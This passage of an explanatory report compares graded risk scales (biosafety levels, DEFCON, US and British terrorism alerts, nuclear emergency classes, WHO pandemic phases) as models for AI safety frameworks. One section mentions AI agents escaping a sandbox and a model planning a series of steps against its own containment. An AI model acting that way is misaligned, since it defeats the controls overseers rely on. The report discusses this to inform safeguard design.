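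Spratt considered the drains the most likely cause of the outbreak, and thought contractors' vehicles may have carried contaminated soil to the first farm. No experiment had proved that live virus left Merial in its waste, and Spratt warned that the cause might never be established. The evidence that the drains were defective is much stronger than the evidence that they caused the outbreak.

### Fixed levels or a judgement for each task

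The World Health Organization (WHO) stopped organising its laboratory guidance around biosafety levels in 2020. That year's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* explains that the old scheme had led people to assume that an organism's risk group determined the laboratory's level. In WHO's view, the risk also depends on what people do with the organism and how competent they are. For example, a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood.

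WHO now asks laboratories to assess each activity, so the organism alone no longer determines which measures a laboratory needs. Staff estimate how likely an exposure or release is and how bad the consequences would be, then add controls if the risk is unacceptable. If they can't reduce the risk enough, the work should not go ahead. WHO has kept a rough scale in which all laboratories follow a set of core requirements, some need "heightened control measures", and a few need "maximum containment measures". ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* matches BSL-2 and BSL-3 to heightened measures and BSL-4 to maximum containment.

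WHO bases its reasoning partly on a review of recent laboratory infections, in which human factors caused most cases and equipment failures caused fewer. It concludes that even the best-designed laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker". Cost also matters, because a poor country that spends its budget on unnecessary ventilation has less for training and testing. In WHO's (2021) example of COVID-19, people could use rapid tests outside a laboratory, but growing the virus required heightened measures. Requiring one level for all work with the virus would therefore have made testing much harder.

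The best argument for fixed levels is consistency. An inspector can check whether a room has two sets of doors more easily than whether somebody's judgement was sound. Staff also face the same expectations when they move between laboratories at the same level, and a hurried manager has a harder time making an exception for one experiment.

Case-by-case assessment has not yet solved this problem. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (Cena-Diez, 2026) compares ten guidance documents and finds that all of them reject an automatic link between risk group and biosafety level, but leave institutions to work out how to apply the principle. Cena-Diez proposes a standard method and wants independent assessors to reach a *kappa*, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of at least 0.6. If two committees would choose the same level for half of all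 tasks by chance, a kappa of 0.6 means that they still disagree on one task in five. Cena-Diez has not yet tested whether assessors at different institutions can reach even 0.6.

The two sides are closer than they may seem, since the US manual keeps its four levels but also requires an assessment of the planned work. Neither side has strong evidence that its approach prevents more infections. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* describes gaps in the evidence behind biosafety measures and warns that unsound procedures can give workers a false sense of security. These gaps weaken the case for both rigid rules and local judgement, because committees need the same missing evidence to assess risks.

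The accidents at CDC and Pirbright don't settle the argument either. A proper assessment of the anthrax work at CDC might have caught the inadequate check, but so might a fixed rule for proving that bacteria are dead. At Pirbright, officials had already put the drains in the strictest category, and better maintenance would have helped more than a better classification method.

Anthropic similarly moved away from numbered levels in 2026, but WHO kept minimum requirements that apply even where the risk is very small, and it could draw on decades of experience with known organisms.

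### How an AI model differs from a virus or a gram of caesium

A nuclear facility can find its initial hazard category by weighing its caesium and comparing the result with the threshold. Biologists can usually choose a biosafety level based on what past infections have shown about an organism. An AI company, however, has to run a new model to find out what it can do.

The US biosafety manual tells laboratories to handle an unfamiliar organism at BSL-4 if it is closely related to one that requires BSL-4, until they have enough evidence to decide otherwise. An AI company could similarly start each new model under the safeguards its most dangerous predecessor needed and relax them only after testing. This would be inconvenient, especially if the new model turned out to be harmless, but it would avoid testing a more capable model under controls meant for a weaker one.

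Radioactive material changes slowly and predictably. A gram of caesium-137 takes about 15 years to decay below the category 3 threshold. Viruses and bacteria can mutate, and scientists can alter them deliberately, but a frozen sample stays much the same. A model's weights also stay the same until someone changes them, but its capabilities may still grow overnight if a developer connects it to better tools or a user finds a better way to prompt it.

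Because the amount of material in a facility can change, the Department of Energy categorises the facility by the most it will ever hold. A model could likewise be graded for the widest access and best tools it will have under the planned use, and graded again before anyone goes beyond them. This would work for access that a company controls, but less well for prompting techniques that users have yet to invent.

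The biggest difference is that a capable model may act against its own containment. The virus at Pirbright escaped through a cracked pipe by accident, and caesium cannot exploit a lapse in security, but OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox.

This difference undermines a shortcut in nuclear safety analysis. The Department of Energy lets analysts leave out an accident that would require many unlikely human actions or errors for which there is no reason or motive. It tells them to consider a wide range of motives, but not an intent to cause harm. That is reasonable for accidents, because mistakes aren't coordinated. But an AI model could plan a long series of otherwise unlikely steps, so a safety case would need to treat such a series as a possible attack.

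## Military readiness and terrorism alerts

An alert state, unlike a biosafety level or a nuclear hazard category, can change overnight, and other people react to the change. A rival government may mistake a higher alert for preparations to attack, and a public that has heard too many warnings may ignore the next one. The United States has kept its military alert scale since 1959 but abandoned its terrorism alert scale after nine years.

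### The five DEFCON levels

DEFCON is short for "defense readiness condition". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, created the scale partly to judge quickly how ready each major command was. The Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* describes the levels as phased increases in combat readiness.

| Level | General meaning |
|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Normal peacetime readiness |
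| DEFCON 4 | More intelligence work and tighter security |
| DEFCON 3 | Readiness above normal |
| DEFCON 2 | A further increase, short of the maximum |
| DEFCON 1 | Maximum readiness |

Two separate emergency conditions cover an attack by missiles already in the air.

These descriptions give little detail about what a bomber crew or a submarine does differently at each level, and the armed forces keep the detailed plans secret. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, found that the Air Force had even classified the fact that US forces went to DEFCON 3 in October 1973, although this was already known.

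According to The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), the president, the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs determine the DEFCON level with the combatant commanders. Different services, commands and bases can be at different levels, which is useful when a crisis, such as one in Korea, requires more readiness from forces in the Pacific than from those in Europe.

Smithsonian Magazine counts at least a dozen alerts for limited areas since 1959, some of which commanders imposed on their own units. It lists only four worldwide increases, in 1960, 1962, 1973 and 2001. The last was to DEFCON 3 after the September 11 attacks, though the military knew that level was a poor fit. The military needed tighter security around its bases, but the scale was designed for war between states.

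### October 1962 and October 1973

On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and US forces went to DEFCON 3. Two days later, the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2, while the rest of the armed forces stayed at DEFCON 3. At DEFCON 2, more than nine-tenths of the command's weapons systems, with nearly 3,000 nuclear weapons, were ready to launch within an hour.

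The commander, General Thomas Power, was following instructions from the Joint Chiefs, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. But he chose to address his bases over an uncoded channel, where Soviet listeners could hear him.

Some commanders wanted the other side to notice their forces' readiness. In a declassified memo published by the National Security Archive, the Air Force general Curtis LeMay argued that US readiness was a clear warning to the communist powers and should deter them. But loading bombers prepares a country to attack as well as to retaliate, and an opponent cannot tell from the bombers which it intends. In October 1962, senior Pentagon officials worked around the clock to keep military operations from accidentally starting a clash, as the National Security Archive (2012) documented from their notes and diaries.

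On 28 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. The Strategic Air Command stayed at DEFCON 2 until 15 November, 18 days later. The delay gave the US time to check that the missiles were leaving, but it prolonged the risks of keeping so many weapons ready to launch.

The 1973 alert was shorter and harder to interpret. During the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed that Soviet and American troops enforce a ceasefire together and warned that the Soviet Union might act alone. President Nixon's advisers met without him on the night of 24 October and put US forces on DEFCON 3. The next day, the United Nations agreed to send a peacekeeping force without troops from the great powers, and the US soon began to lower the alert.

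The alert was meant to deter the Soviet Union, and the timing suggests that it did. However, Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's discussions, later recalled that the leaders had not decided to intervene and that the alert puzzled and angered them. If he was right, there was little to deter, but the alert would have looked successful either way because no Soviet troops arrived.

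Governments have also raised readiness when no new danger required it. According to Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert in October 1969 to convince Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. President Putin put Russia's strategic forces on "special combat readiness" after invading Ukraine in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. An alert level becomes a worse measure of danger when leaders raise it to send a message.

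### Accidents at high readiness

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that higher readiness can make an accident more likely. During an alert, crews handle more armed weapons, more aircraft are in the air, and officers have less time to check a warning. Sagan built on Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents*, which holds that serious accidents are eventually inevitable in systems where parts interact in unforeseen ways and one failure quickly leads to another.

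In one of Sagan's examples, on 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was actually a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead. Pilots there had been told there would be no drills at DEFCON 3, so they ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

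Linking the alarms and banning drills were both sensible precautions, but together they nearly sent nuclear-armed aircraft into the air because of a bear.

A safeguard can produce the false warning it was meant to prevent. In the 1960s, the US kept a bomber flying near Thule, its early-warning radar base in Greenland, so that if the base stopped responding, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968, a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the crash had destroyed the base, the US would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as it expected to in a Soviet attack.

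At Thule, the extra layer created a new way for the system to fail. The beta-factor model of common-cause failure does not account for this, because in that model an extra layer may add very little protection but can never make matters worse.

Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations* are more optimistic. They point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. They credit leaders who put safety first, backups for people as well as machines, constant training, and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation. Todd La Porte, a leading member of the group, replied to Sagan that they had never claimed such organisations could rule out accidents.

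Two false warnings at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) test these views. On 9 November 1979, its screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. On 3 June 1980, a failed computer chip caused the screens to show a changing number of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The fault recurred three days later.

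Campbell (1985), in *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts*, wrote that the American and Soviet systems assumed that everything would work as intended and nothing would happen until it was supposed to. The chip failure contradicted the first assumption, and the military training data mistaken for a real attack contradicted the second.

The high-reliability researchers can point out that people with independent sensors caught both errors, and that NORAD moved its software testing off the live system after the first one. Sagan could reply that NORAD should have learned that lesson much earlier, because on 28 October 1962 a test tape made radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, believe that a missile had been launched from Cuba. In 1981, Sheena Phillips complained that the early-warning system was still unreliable and that its management was split between four parts of the Air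 Force.

Both false warnings were easier to dismiss because officers had no other reason to expect an attack. Suppose a screen full of missiles is a thousand times as likely during a real attack as on an ordinary day. If officers initially put the chance of an attack that day at one in a million, the warning would raise it to only about 0.1 per cent. In a crisis, they might start at 1 per cent, and the same warning would raise it to about 91 per cent. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 are therefore good evidence that NORAD's checks worked in peacetime, but much weaker evidence that they would have worked at DEFCON 2.

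### A colour for the risk of terrorism

In March 2002, the White House announced the Homeland Security Advisory System, which graded the risk of terrorism as low (green), guarded (blue), elevated (yellow), high (orange) or severe (red). After the Department of Homeland Security was created, its secretary decided on changes to the national level in consultation with the Homeland Security Council, a group of senior officials, according to *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

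Two of the five pieces of graded readiness were missing from the start. Shapiro and Cohen found in *Color Bind* (2007) that the presidential directive never defined a high or severe risk. A federal plan from January 2001 had described in detail the kinds of intelligence that would trigger each of its levels. The new scale also combined an attack's probability with its severity, so yellow could mean a small chance of a catastrophe or a larger chance of a minor attack.

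Agencies and local officials also never worked out what they would do at each colour. The designers had expected them to do so within a year, but they had more pressing work. Participants in two large national exercises, in 2003 and 2005, did not know what protective actions to expect at red. Some plans also conflicted. One city intended to evacuate people into a neighbouring state, whose own red-alert plan included closing its highways.

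The alert level started at yellow and first rose to orange for two weeks from 10 September 2002, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Chronology of Changes to the Homeland Security Advisory System*. By mid-2007 it had gone to orange eight times. Officials used red once, in August 2006, for flights from the United Kingdom after police there broke up a terrorist plot.

The level never dropped below yellow and did not change after 2006, as the Los Angeles Times (2011) noted when the government announced a replacement. No written criterion described when the country would be safe enough for blue, and a secretary who lowered the level would be blamed if an attack followed. Leaving it at yellow carried less political risk but made yellow uninformative.

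Politics influenced decisions to lower the alert level as well as decisions to raise it. Shapiro and Cohen report that in February 2003 the Bush administration lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could raise the level again when the Iraq war began without going to red. An official told reporters that red would mean closing public facilities and might cause panic.

After the London bombings of July 2005, the Department of Homeland Security raised the level to orange for US mass transit, though it had no specific, credible information about an attack in the US. This contradicted the stricter internal standard it had set two years earlier. The department returned the level to yellow 36 days later. Shapiro and Cohen attribute the return to the same lack of specific threats, and conclude that the alert looked arbitrary. The department gave a different reason in its chronology, that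 longer-term security measures were now in place. If so, these measures had replaced the temporary alert, but commuters could not have known that from the colour alone.

### Why repeated alerts lost their effect

Polls in 2003 and early 2004 showed that most Americans knew the current colour but few acted on it. In March 2003, 73 per cent correctly named the level. In the polls that Shapiro and Cohen cite, 57 per cent thought the system provided useful information, and only 9 per cent had changed their routines because of an alert.

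The officials who had to pay for extra security also responded less over time. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but not during later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert but stayed at yellow after that because the later warnings were too vague. Federal grants covered only part of the cost, and only for some places. Rural communities, which had no obvious reason to expect an attack, found nationwide alerts confusing and expensive.

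Shapiro and Cohen explain the decline with Bayes's rule, the same reasoning that makes a missile warning more believable in a crisis. Suppose people think there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack in a given month, and that the government would issue an alert before 80 per cent of attacks and in 5 per cent of months when no attack was coming. An alert would raise their estimate of the chance of an attack to about 14 per cent. If a series of false alarms then led them to raise the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent, the next alert would raise their estimate of the chance of an attack to only about 4 per cent.

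Each owner then has to consider how many other places the alert covers. Suppose the owner of a shopping centre could spend $20,000 on extra guards to avert a loss of $10 million. Under the cost-loss rule, this is worthwhile if the chance of an attack there is above 0.2 per cent. If a trusted alert covers 50 equally likely targets, the chance of an attack on each is 0.28 per cent, so the guards are worthwhile. The chance falls below the threshold if the alert for those 50 targets is distrusted (0.08 per cent) or if a trusted alert covers 1,000 targets (0.014 per cent).

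An alert can lose public trust even when it works. If extra police deter an attacker, the public sees only that nothing happened, and the government usually cannot reveal enough to prove that the alert prevented an attack. Politicians also have a reason to claim successes they did not have. By August 2004, about 40 per cent of Americans thought that politics at least partly explained the changes in alert level. Shapiro and Cohen cite research showing that President Bush's approval rating rose by nearly 3 per cent after major terror warnings. That made it reasonable to suspect that the level was being raised for political gain, though it doesn't prove that anyone did so.

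More specific warnings would help, and most reviewers asked for them. Even federal agencies told the GAO in 2005 that they lacked the information to choose protective measures. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (2009) that an alert is ineffective if it creates dread and gives people nothing to do. But naming a target can reveal intelligence sources and persuade everyone else to relax. Terrorists can also switch targets. The group behind the 2002 Bali bombings first considered the US embassy in Jakarta but chose easier targets after seeing how well guarded it was.

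People do not always ignore warnings that come often. Israel issued 578 specific terrorism warnings in 2005, more than one a day, and alert citizens there have stopped several suicide bombers. The comparison with the United States is limited because Israelis had seen many more real attacks, so they had more reason to take each warning seriously.

Shapiro and Cohen proposed that the government agree on responses with states and businesses before a crisis. Each alert colour would require only inexpensive measures, such as updating telephone lists. Officials could then add specific measures for a region, such as doubling the guards at certain factories, but would need stronger intelligence to justify more disruptive measures. A factory manager could infer how serious the threat was from the measure requested, without seeing the secret intelligence. The proposal's weakness is that the negotiations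 would take time and money, and the original system failed because nobody did that work.

### The 2009 review and alerts that expire

In 2009 a task force of former officials, mayors, police chiefs and others reviewed the system. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), it found that the alerts had worked reasonably well for governments, companies and emergency services, but poorly for the public. The task force pointed to the detailed plans that many institutions had written for each level, but useful plans do not show that people still responded to the alerts. Shapiro and Cohen are more critical. They credit the system with providing a common language, but conclude that state and local officials had largely stopped using it.

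The task force split evenly on whether to keep the colours, but its most practical advice was about lowering the alert level. In its executive summary, reproduced by Security Debrief, it complained that the level rose more easily than it fell, and wrote that "the escalators need to run both ways". It wanted three levels instead of five, with guarded as the normal level. A raised alert would return to guarded within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified extending it. Afterwards, the government would tell the public what had happened to the threat.

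At the council's meeting, one member complained that New York and Washington had effectively been at "permanent orange" since 2001. The chairman, William Webster, replied that anyone who wanted to keep an alert in place should have to justify it. Under that rule an alert ends if officials do nothing, which reverses the usual incentive. The AI frameworks have no comparable default, so a restriction stays until the developer decides to lift it. This is safer for a lasting hazard, such as a dangerous ability, than for a temporary alarm.

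In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which issues written alerts. An "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat, and an "imminent" one warns of a more specific threat expected very soon. Each alert describes the threat and what people can do about it. According to Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, each also has an expiry date, though the secretary can extend, change or cancel the alert before then.

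The new system at first avoided a permanent yellow because, as Grossman (2015) found in *The Problem of Warning*, it had issued no alerts since it began. This may be because no threat met the criteria, or because officials had become too reluctant to issue a warning. Events such as the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing don't show which explanation is right, since officials may have had no advance knowledge of them.

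In 2015, the Department of Homeland Security added bulletins about the general threat from terrorism. A bulletin from November 2017 ran for six months and followed another issued that May (Department of Homeland Security, 2016). Each had an end date, but the department could keep a general warning in force by issuing one bulletin after another. An expiry date means that somebody must decide whether to renew a warning, but it does not ensure that they re-examine the evidence.

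### How Britain separates threat from response

In Britain, different people are responsible for judging the terrorist threat and choosing the precautions. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a group of intelligence analysts based at the security service MI5, sets the national threat level according to how likely an attack is. The five levels are low, moderate, substantial (an attack is likely), severe (highly likely) and critical (highly likely in the near future).

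Those responsible for security at government sites and other important places use a separate scale, with normal, heightened and exceptional response levels. They weigh the threat level, each site's weaknesses and how much risk is acceptable, so a crowded airport and a remote warehouse can respond differently to the same national threat level. With separate scales, analysts do not have to understate the threat to avoid the expense of a higher level, and a minister who wants more guards does not have to claim that an attack has become more likely. OpenAI also judges a model's ability and its safeguards separately, but it makes both decisions itself.

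According to Shapiro and Cohen, Britain used to share its threat levels only with officials and important industries, and warned the public only when people could do something to protect themselves. The government began publishing the national level in August 2006, which made the British system more like the American one.

After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, the analysts raised the level to critical because the bomber might have had accomplices still at large. Soldiers took over some guard duties so that armed police could work elsewhere. Four days later, after a series of arrests, the analysts lowered the level to severe based on the new evidence. Severe still meant that another attack was highly likely.

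Britain has used the lower levels as little as the US did. The national level never fell below substantial in the first 15 years after Britain began publishing it. Separating the threat from the response allowed a site to return to normal precautions without waiting for analysts to describe the threat as low, though it did not make them more willing to do so.

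## Emergency classes at nuclear plants, pandemic phases and bank capital triggers

The American and British terrorism scales graded what analysts thought other people might do. Nuclear plants, the World Health Organization and US bank regulators base their scales on things that are easier to observe: the state of a reactor's barriers, the spread of a virus and the size of a bank's capital. A good measure helps people settle many of the arguments that undermined the colour codes, but it can still come too late or track something other than what people care about.

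### Four classes and a fifteen-minute clock

US nuclear plants sort emergencies into four classes. Each plant writes its own scheme, usually based on NEI 99-01, a model from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. The table follows the 2012 version, *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*.

| Class | What is happening | What follows |
|---|---|---|
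| Notification of Unusual Event | Plant safety may be declining, but any release needs no response off the site | Operators get ready |
| Alert | Plant safety has declined substantially, or may have | Emergency staff stand ready |
| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff take up their posts |
| General Emergency | The core is suffering severe damage or soon will, and containment may fail | Measures to protect the public begin |

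For radioactive releases, the thresholds for the upper three classes rise tenfold at each step. A projected dose of 10 millirem at the edge of the site triggers an Alert, 100 millirem a Site Area Emergency and 1,000 millirem (1 rem) a General Emergency. One rem is the lowest dose at which the Environmental Protection Agency advises protecting the public.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, expects staff to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of having the readings that call for one. They then have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. If a threshold requires a condition to last half an hour, the emergency director should declare the emergency as soon as it is clear that the condition will last that long.

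The director also has some discretion, mostly to act sooner. If a reading is about to cross a threshold, the director should classify the event as though it already had. If no threshold fits, the director can choose a class from the general definitions. Staff must check that a reading is genuine, which allows a little delay, but the time they spend checking counts toward the deadline.

### From Alert to General Emergency

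Three barriers keep a reactor's radioactive material away from the public. The innermost is the *cladding*, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. The second is the coolant system, made up of the reactor vessel and its pipes, and the third is the containment structure around it. NEI 99-01 marks each barrier as intact, potentially lost or lost, and then applies these rules:

- *Alert.* The cladding or the coolant system is lost or potentially lost.
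- *Site Area Emergency.* Any two barriers are lost or potentially lost.
- *General Emergency.* Two barriers are lost, and the third is lost or potentially lost.

A containment problem alone does not produce an Alert, because the table gives more weight to the two inner barriers. The table applies only while the reactor is hot. Separate thresholds apply once the reactor has shut down and cooled, since staff may have opened its barriers for maintenance.

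Suppose a pipe starts to leak at a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind in the United States. The times below are invented. The thresholds come from the 2024 revision of NEI 99-01, except the core temperatures, which are the 2012 version's suggested values for plants without their own figures.

| Time | What the operators find | State of the barriers | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | They cannot isolate the leak, and it requires emergency core cooling | Coolant system potentially lost | Alert |
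| 02:30 | The coolant has lost the margin that keeps it below boiling | Coolant system lost | Alert |
| 03:10 | Temperatures at the core exit pass 700°F (371°C) | Coolant system lost, cladding potentially lost | Site Area Emergency |
| 03:40 | Temperatures pass 1,200°F (649°C), and staff begin the procedure for restoring cooling | Coolant system and cladding lost | Site Area Emergency |
| 03:55 | The procedure has not worked after 15 minutes | Coolant system and cladding lost, containment potentially lost | General Emergency |

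If the staff used all the time allowed, local officials would hear of the General Emergency at 04:25. A good director would probably have declared it before 03:55, after seeing that the procedure was not working.

The containment building may still be undamaged at 03:55. The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that nobody can reliably predict how containment will behave once the core is badly damaged, so an intact building does not justify withholding a General Emergency. At boiling-water reactors, the other common kind, a radiation reading corresponding to 20 per cent cladding failure therefore counts as a potential loss of containment, even if the building is undamaged.

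The failure of lower barriers thus defines the upper classes. The response at the top is to move or shelter people, and it is designed to work even if all three barriers fail, though it still depends on things such as working instruments and passable roads. No AI framework has a level whose response is designed to work after its other safeguards have failed.

Counting barriers is less useful if one event can defeat several of them. NEI 99-01 deals with this partly by letting a single reading count against more than one barrier. If the water in a boiling-water reactor falls to the top of the fuel and operators cannot restore it, that counts as a loss of the coolant system and a potential loss of the cladding, so the plant goes straight to a Site Area Emergency. NEI 99-01 also classifies some events without counting barriers. A hot reactor that loses all alternating-current power for more than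 15 minutes goes to a Site Area Emergency even if every barrier is intact, because a long blackout can lead to the loss of all of them.

The scheme is weaker when several reactors have problems at once. Two conditions that each call for an Alert still produce only an Alert, even if they affect different reactors. This keeps the rule simple, but two damaged reactors have to share the same engineers and pumps.

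### What Three Mile Island and Fukushima changed

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape from the reactor. The coolant was boiling within about ten minutes. Operators mistakenly believed the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The plant declared a site emergency nearly three hours into the accident and a general emergency about half an hour later.

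Today's thresholds would have required an Alert within the first half-hour because the coolant was boiling. This assumes that the operators would have believed their instruments, which no classification scheme can guarantee.

The NRC issued its first guidance on emergency thresholds in 1979, according to its *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025), and published joint criteria with the Federal Emergency Management Agency in November 1980. Under the current rules, a new reactor cannot get an operating licence unless the NRC finds reasonable assurance that people can and will take adequate protective measures in an emergency. Local readiness is therefore a condition of running the plant. The designers of the terrorism colour codes never secured a comparable requirement for states and cities.

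Studies after the accident showed that neutron detectors at this kind of reactor behave erratically when the core is no longer under water. NEI 99-01 now lists erratic readings among the signs of an uncovered core at a shut-down reactor, so a reading that looks like an instrument fault can help to trigger an emergency declaration.

At Fukushima in March 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies and three reactor cores were damaged. US officials also feared for days that a pool of used fuel, which is outside the three barriers, had run dry. Nobody could measure the water level at the time, but the pools kept enough water to prevent damage. The NRC then ordered US plants to install reliable water-level gauges in their pools, and the Nuclear Energy Institute added three thresholds based on their readings.

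Fukushima also shows that a high alert can do harm. Japanese authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture, many among elderly people, to the strains of evacuation and displacement. An evacuation threshold that is too low may therefore cause deaths, which is one reason to base it on projected doses and failed barriers.

The 2024 revision is the best evidence of what plants have learned from using the scheme. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-01 Revision 7 Change Summary* (2024) explains that the revision deleted a threshold that required staff to analyse a liquid sample, which could take several hours, although they had 15 minutes to declare an emergency. Many plants' temporary gauges could not be used to assess another threshold, which was based on water level, so staff now check whether low water has caused a loss of cooling flow for more than 30 minutes.

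Other changes should reduce false alarms. Radiation monitors inside containment can pick up radiation from pipes that are not leaking, so operators now need a second sign of a leak before they treat a high reading as loss of the coolant system. A tornado strike inside the plant's protected area is no longer an emergency unless it has consequences, and toxic gas that blocks access to equipment has moved from Alert to Unusual Event.

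The association represents companies that pay for each response, so it has an interest in fewer declarations. Its reasons are mostly convincing, since a plant undamaged by a tornado gains little from activating its emergency plan. But the association's interest makes the regulator's approval important. The NRC endorsed the revision in September 2025, after a public comment period.

Plants practise the scheme regularly. The NRC tracks how often staff classify emergencies, notify officials and recommend protective actions correctly and on time, and gives a plant closer attention if its success rate over two years falls below 90 per cent. Good results show that staff can apply the rules under time pressure, but they are weaker evidence of how staff would perform in an accident like Fukushima, where workers had to connect car batteries to read some of the gauges. Since Three Mile Island, US plants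 have declared a General Emergency, the highest class, only in drills.

### Six phases of a pandemic

WHO had just revised its influenza phases when a new H1N1 virus appeared in April 2009. The phases tracked where the virus came from and how far it had spread.

| Phase | What WHO had to observe |
|---|---|
| 1 | No reports of an animal flu virus infecting people |
| 2 | An animal flu virus has infected people |
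| 3 | Scattered cases or small clusters, without enough spread between people to sustain outbreaks |
| 4 | Spread between people that can sustain outbreaks in a community |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region |
| 6 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least one more country, in another region |

The phases in the table do not depend on how ill people become. A virus that caused a mild cough and one that killed a tenth of the people it infected would both reach phase 6 once they had spread across two regions.

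WHO told governments on 25 April that the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern (Neira, 2010, *Pandemic H1N1 2010*). This is the formal alarm under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that governs how countries report and respond to such events. WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April and phase 5 two days later, but did not declare phase 6 until 11 June. By then, laboratories had confirmed nearly 30,000 cases in 74 countries, with 144 deaths.

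The evidence for phase 6 was arguably strong enough in May. Several governments had urged WHO to consider severity before it used the word "pandemic", because they feared the public would expect something like the 1918 flu. The phases had a clear measure, but officials hesitated because the name of the top phase suggested severity, which the measure did not cover.

Declaring phase 6 was also expensive because it activated vaccine contracts that some governments had signed, and several ended up with large amounts they did not need. Critics accused WHO of removing references to severity from its guidelines in April 2009. WHO denied this, according to IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010).

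WHO had removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website, and the Council of Europe later cited the change. This gave critics some evidence that WHO had lowered its threshold for a pandemic, but the evidence is weak because the formal phases had already depended on transmission in the 2005 version. The edit is better evidence that WHO had given people two different ideas of what a pandemic was.

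### The Fineberg review and the redesign

WHO commissioned an outside review, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine. The draft report called the definition of a pandemic and its phases "needlessly complex" and criticised WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret (Cheng, *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed*, 2011). The committee thought WHO had otherwise performed well in many ways. It also cleared WHO of malfeasance (IP-Watch, *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic*, 2011).

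Secrecy may have protected the advisers from lobbying, but it also kept outsiders from checking them for conflicts of interest. That made the suspicion about vaccine companies harder to dispel, even if it was wrong. WHO's member states accepted the review in May 2011 and, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*, urged governments to support its 15 recommendations.

In 2013, WHO replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It also stopped tying national action to the global phase, so each country now assesses its own risk. A separate assessment of severity covers how easily the virus spreads, how ill it makes people and how much strain it puts on health care. The new design keeps the assessment of the threat separate from the choice of response, as Britain's terrorism scales do.

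The new phases covered only influenza. When COVID-19 appeared, the highest formal alarm was still the international emergency, which WHO declared on 30 January 2020, when there were about 100 known cases and no deaths outside China. Many governments took strict measures only in March, around the time the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the outbreak a pandemic. That word received far more attention than the emergency declaration, although only the declaration had legal force under the regulations.

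That doesn't prove that using the word earlier would have led to earlier action, because by March governments could also see hospitals in northern Italy running out of beds. Still, the formal alarm worked poorly as a top level, since many governments did not treat it as urgent.

WHO's members therefore added a level in June 2024, in amendments to the regulations that took effect in September 2025. A *pandemic emergency* is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that also meets four conditions:

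1. It has spread widely within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It has exceeded the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It has caused substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action across governments and societies.

The second condition resembles the nuclear classes because it refers to the failure of a defence. It measures the strain on hospitals, which the 2009 phases left out. A mild virus can spread everywhere without filling hospitals. The words "high risk" allow the director-general to declare the emergency before hospitals are full, after hearing from a committee of experts.

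The drawback is that the test is less precise. Two epidemiologists could usually agree on whether a virus was spreading in two regions, but might disagree for weeks about whether it was at high risk of overwhelming health systems. The new level also requires little action by itself, and the United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

### Five categories for banks

US bank regulators use a much more binding scale. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover. Losses grew, and the clean-up cost taxpayers more than $100 billion. In 1991, Congress responded with *prompt corrective action*, which requires regulators to take certain steps as a bank's capital falls.

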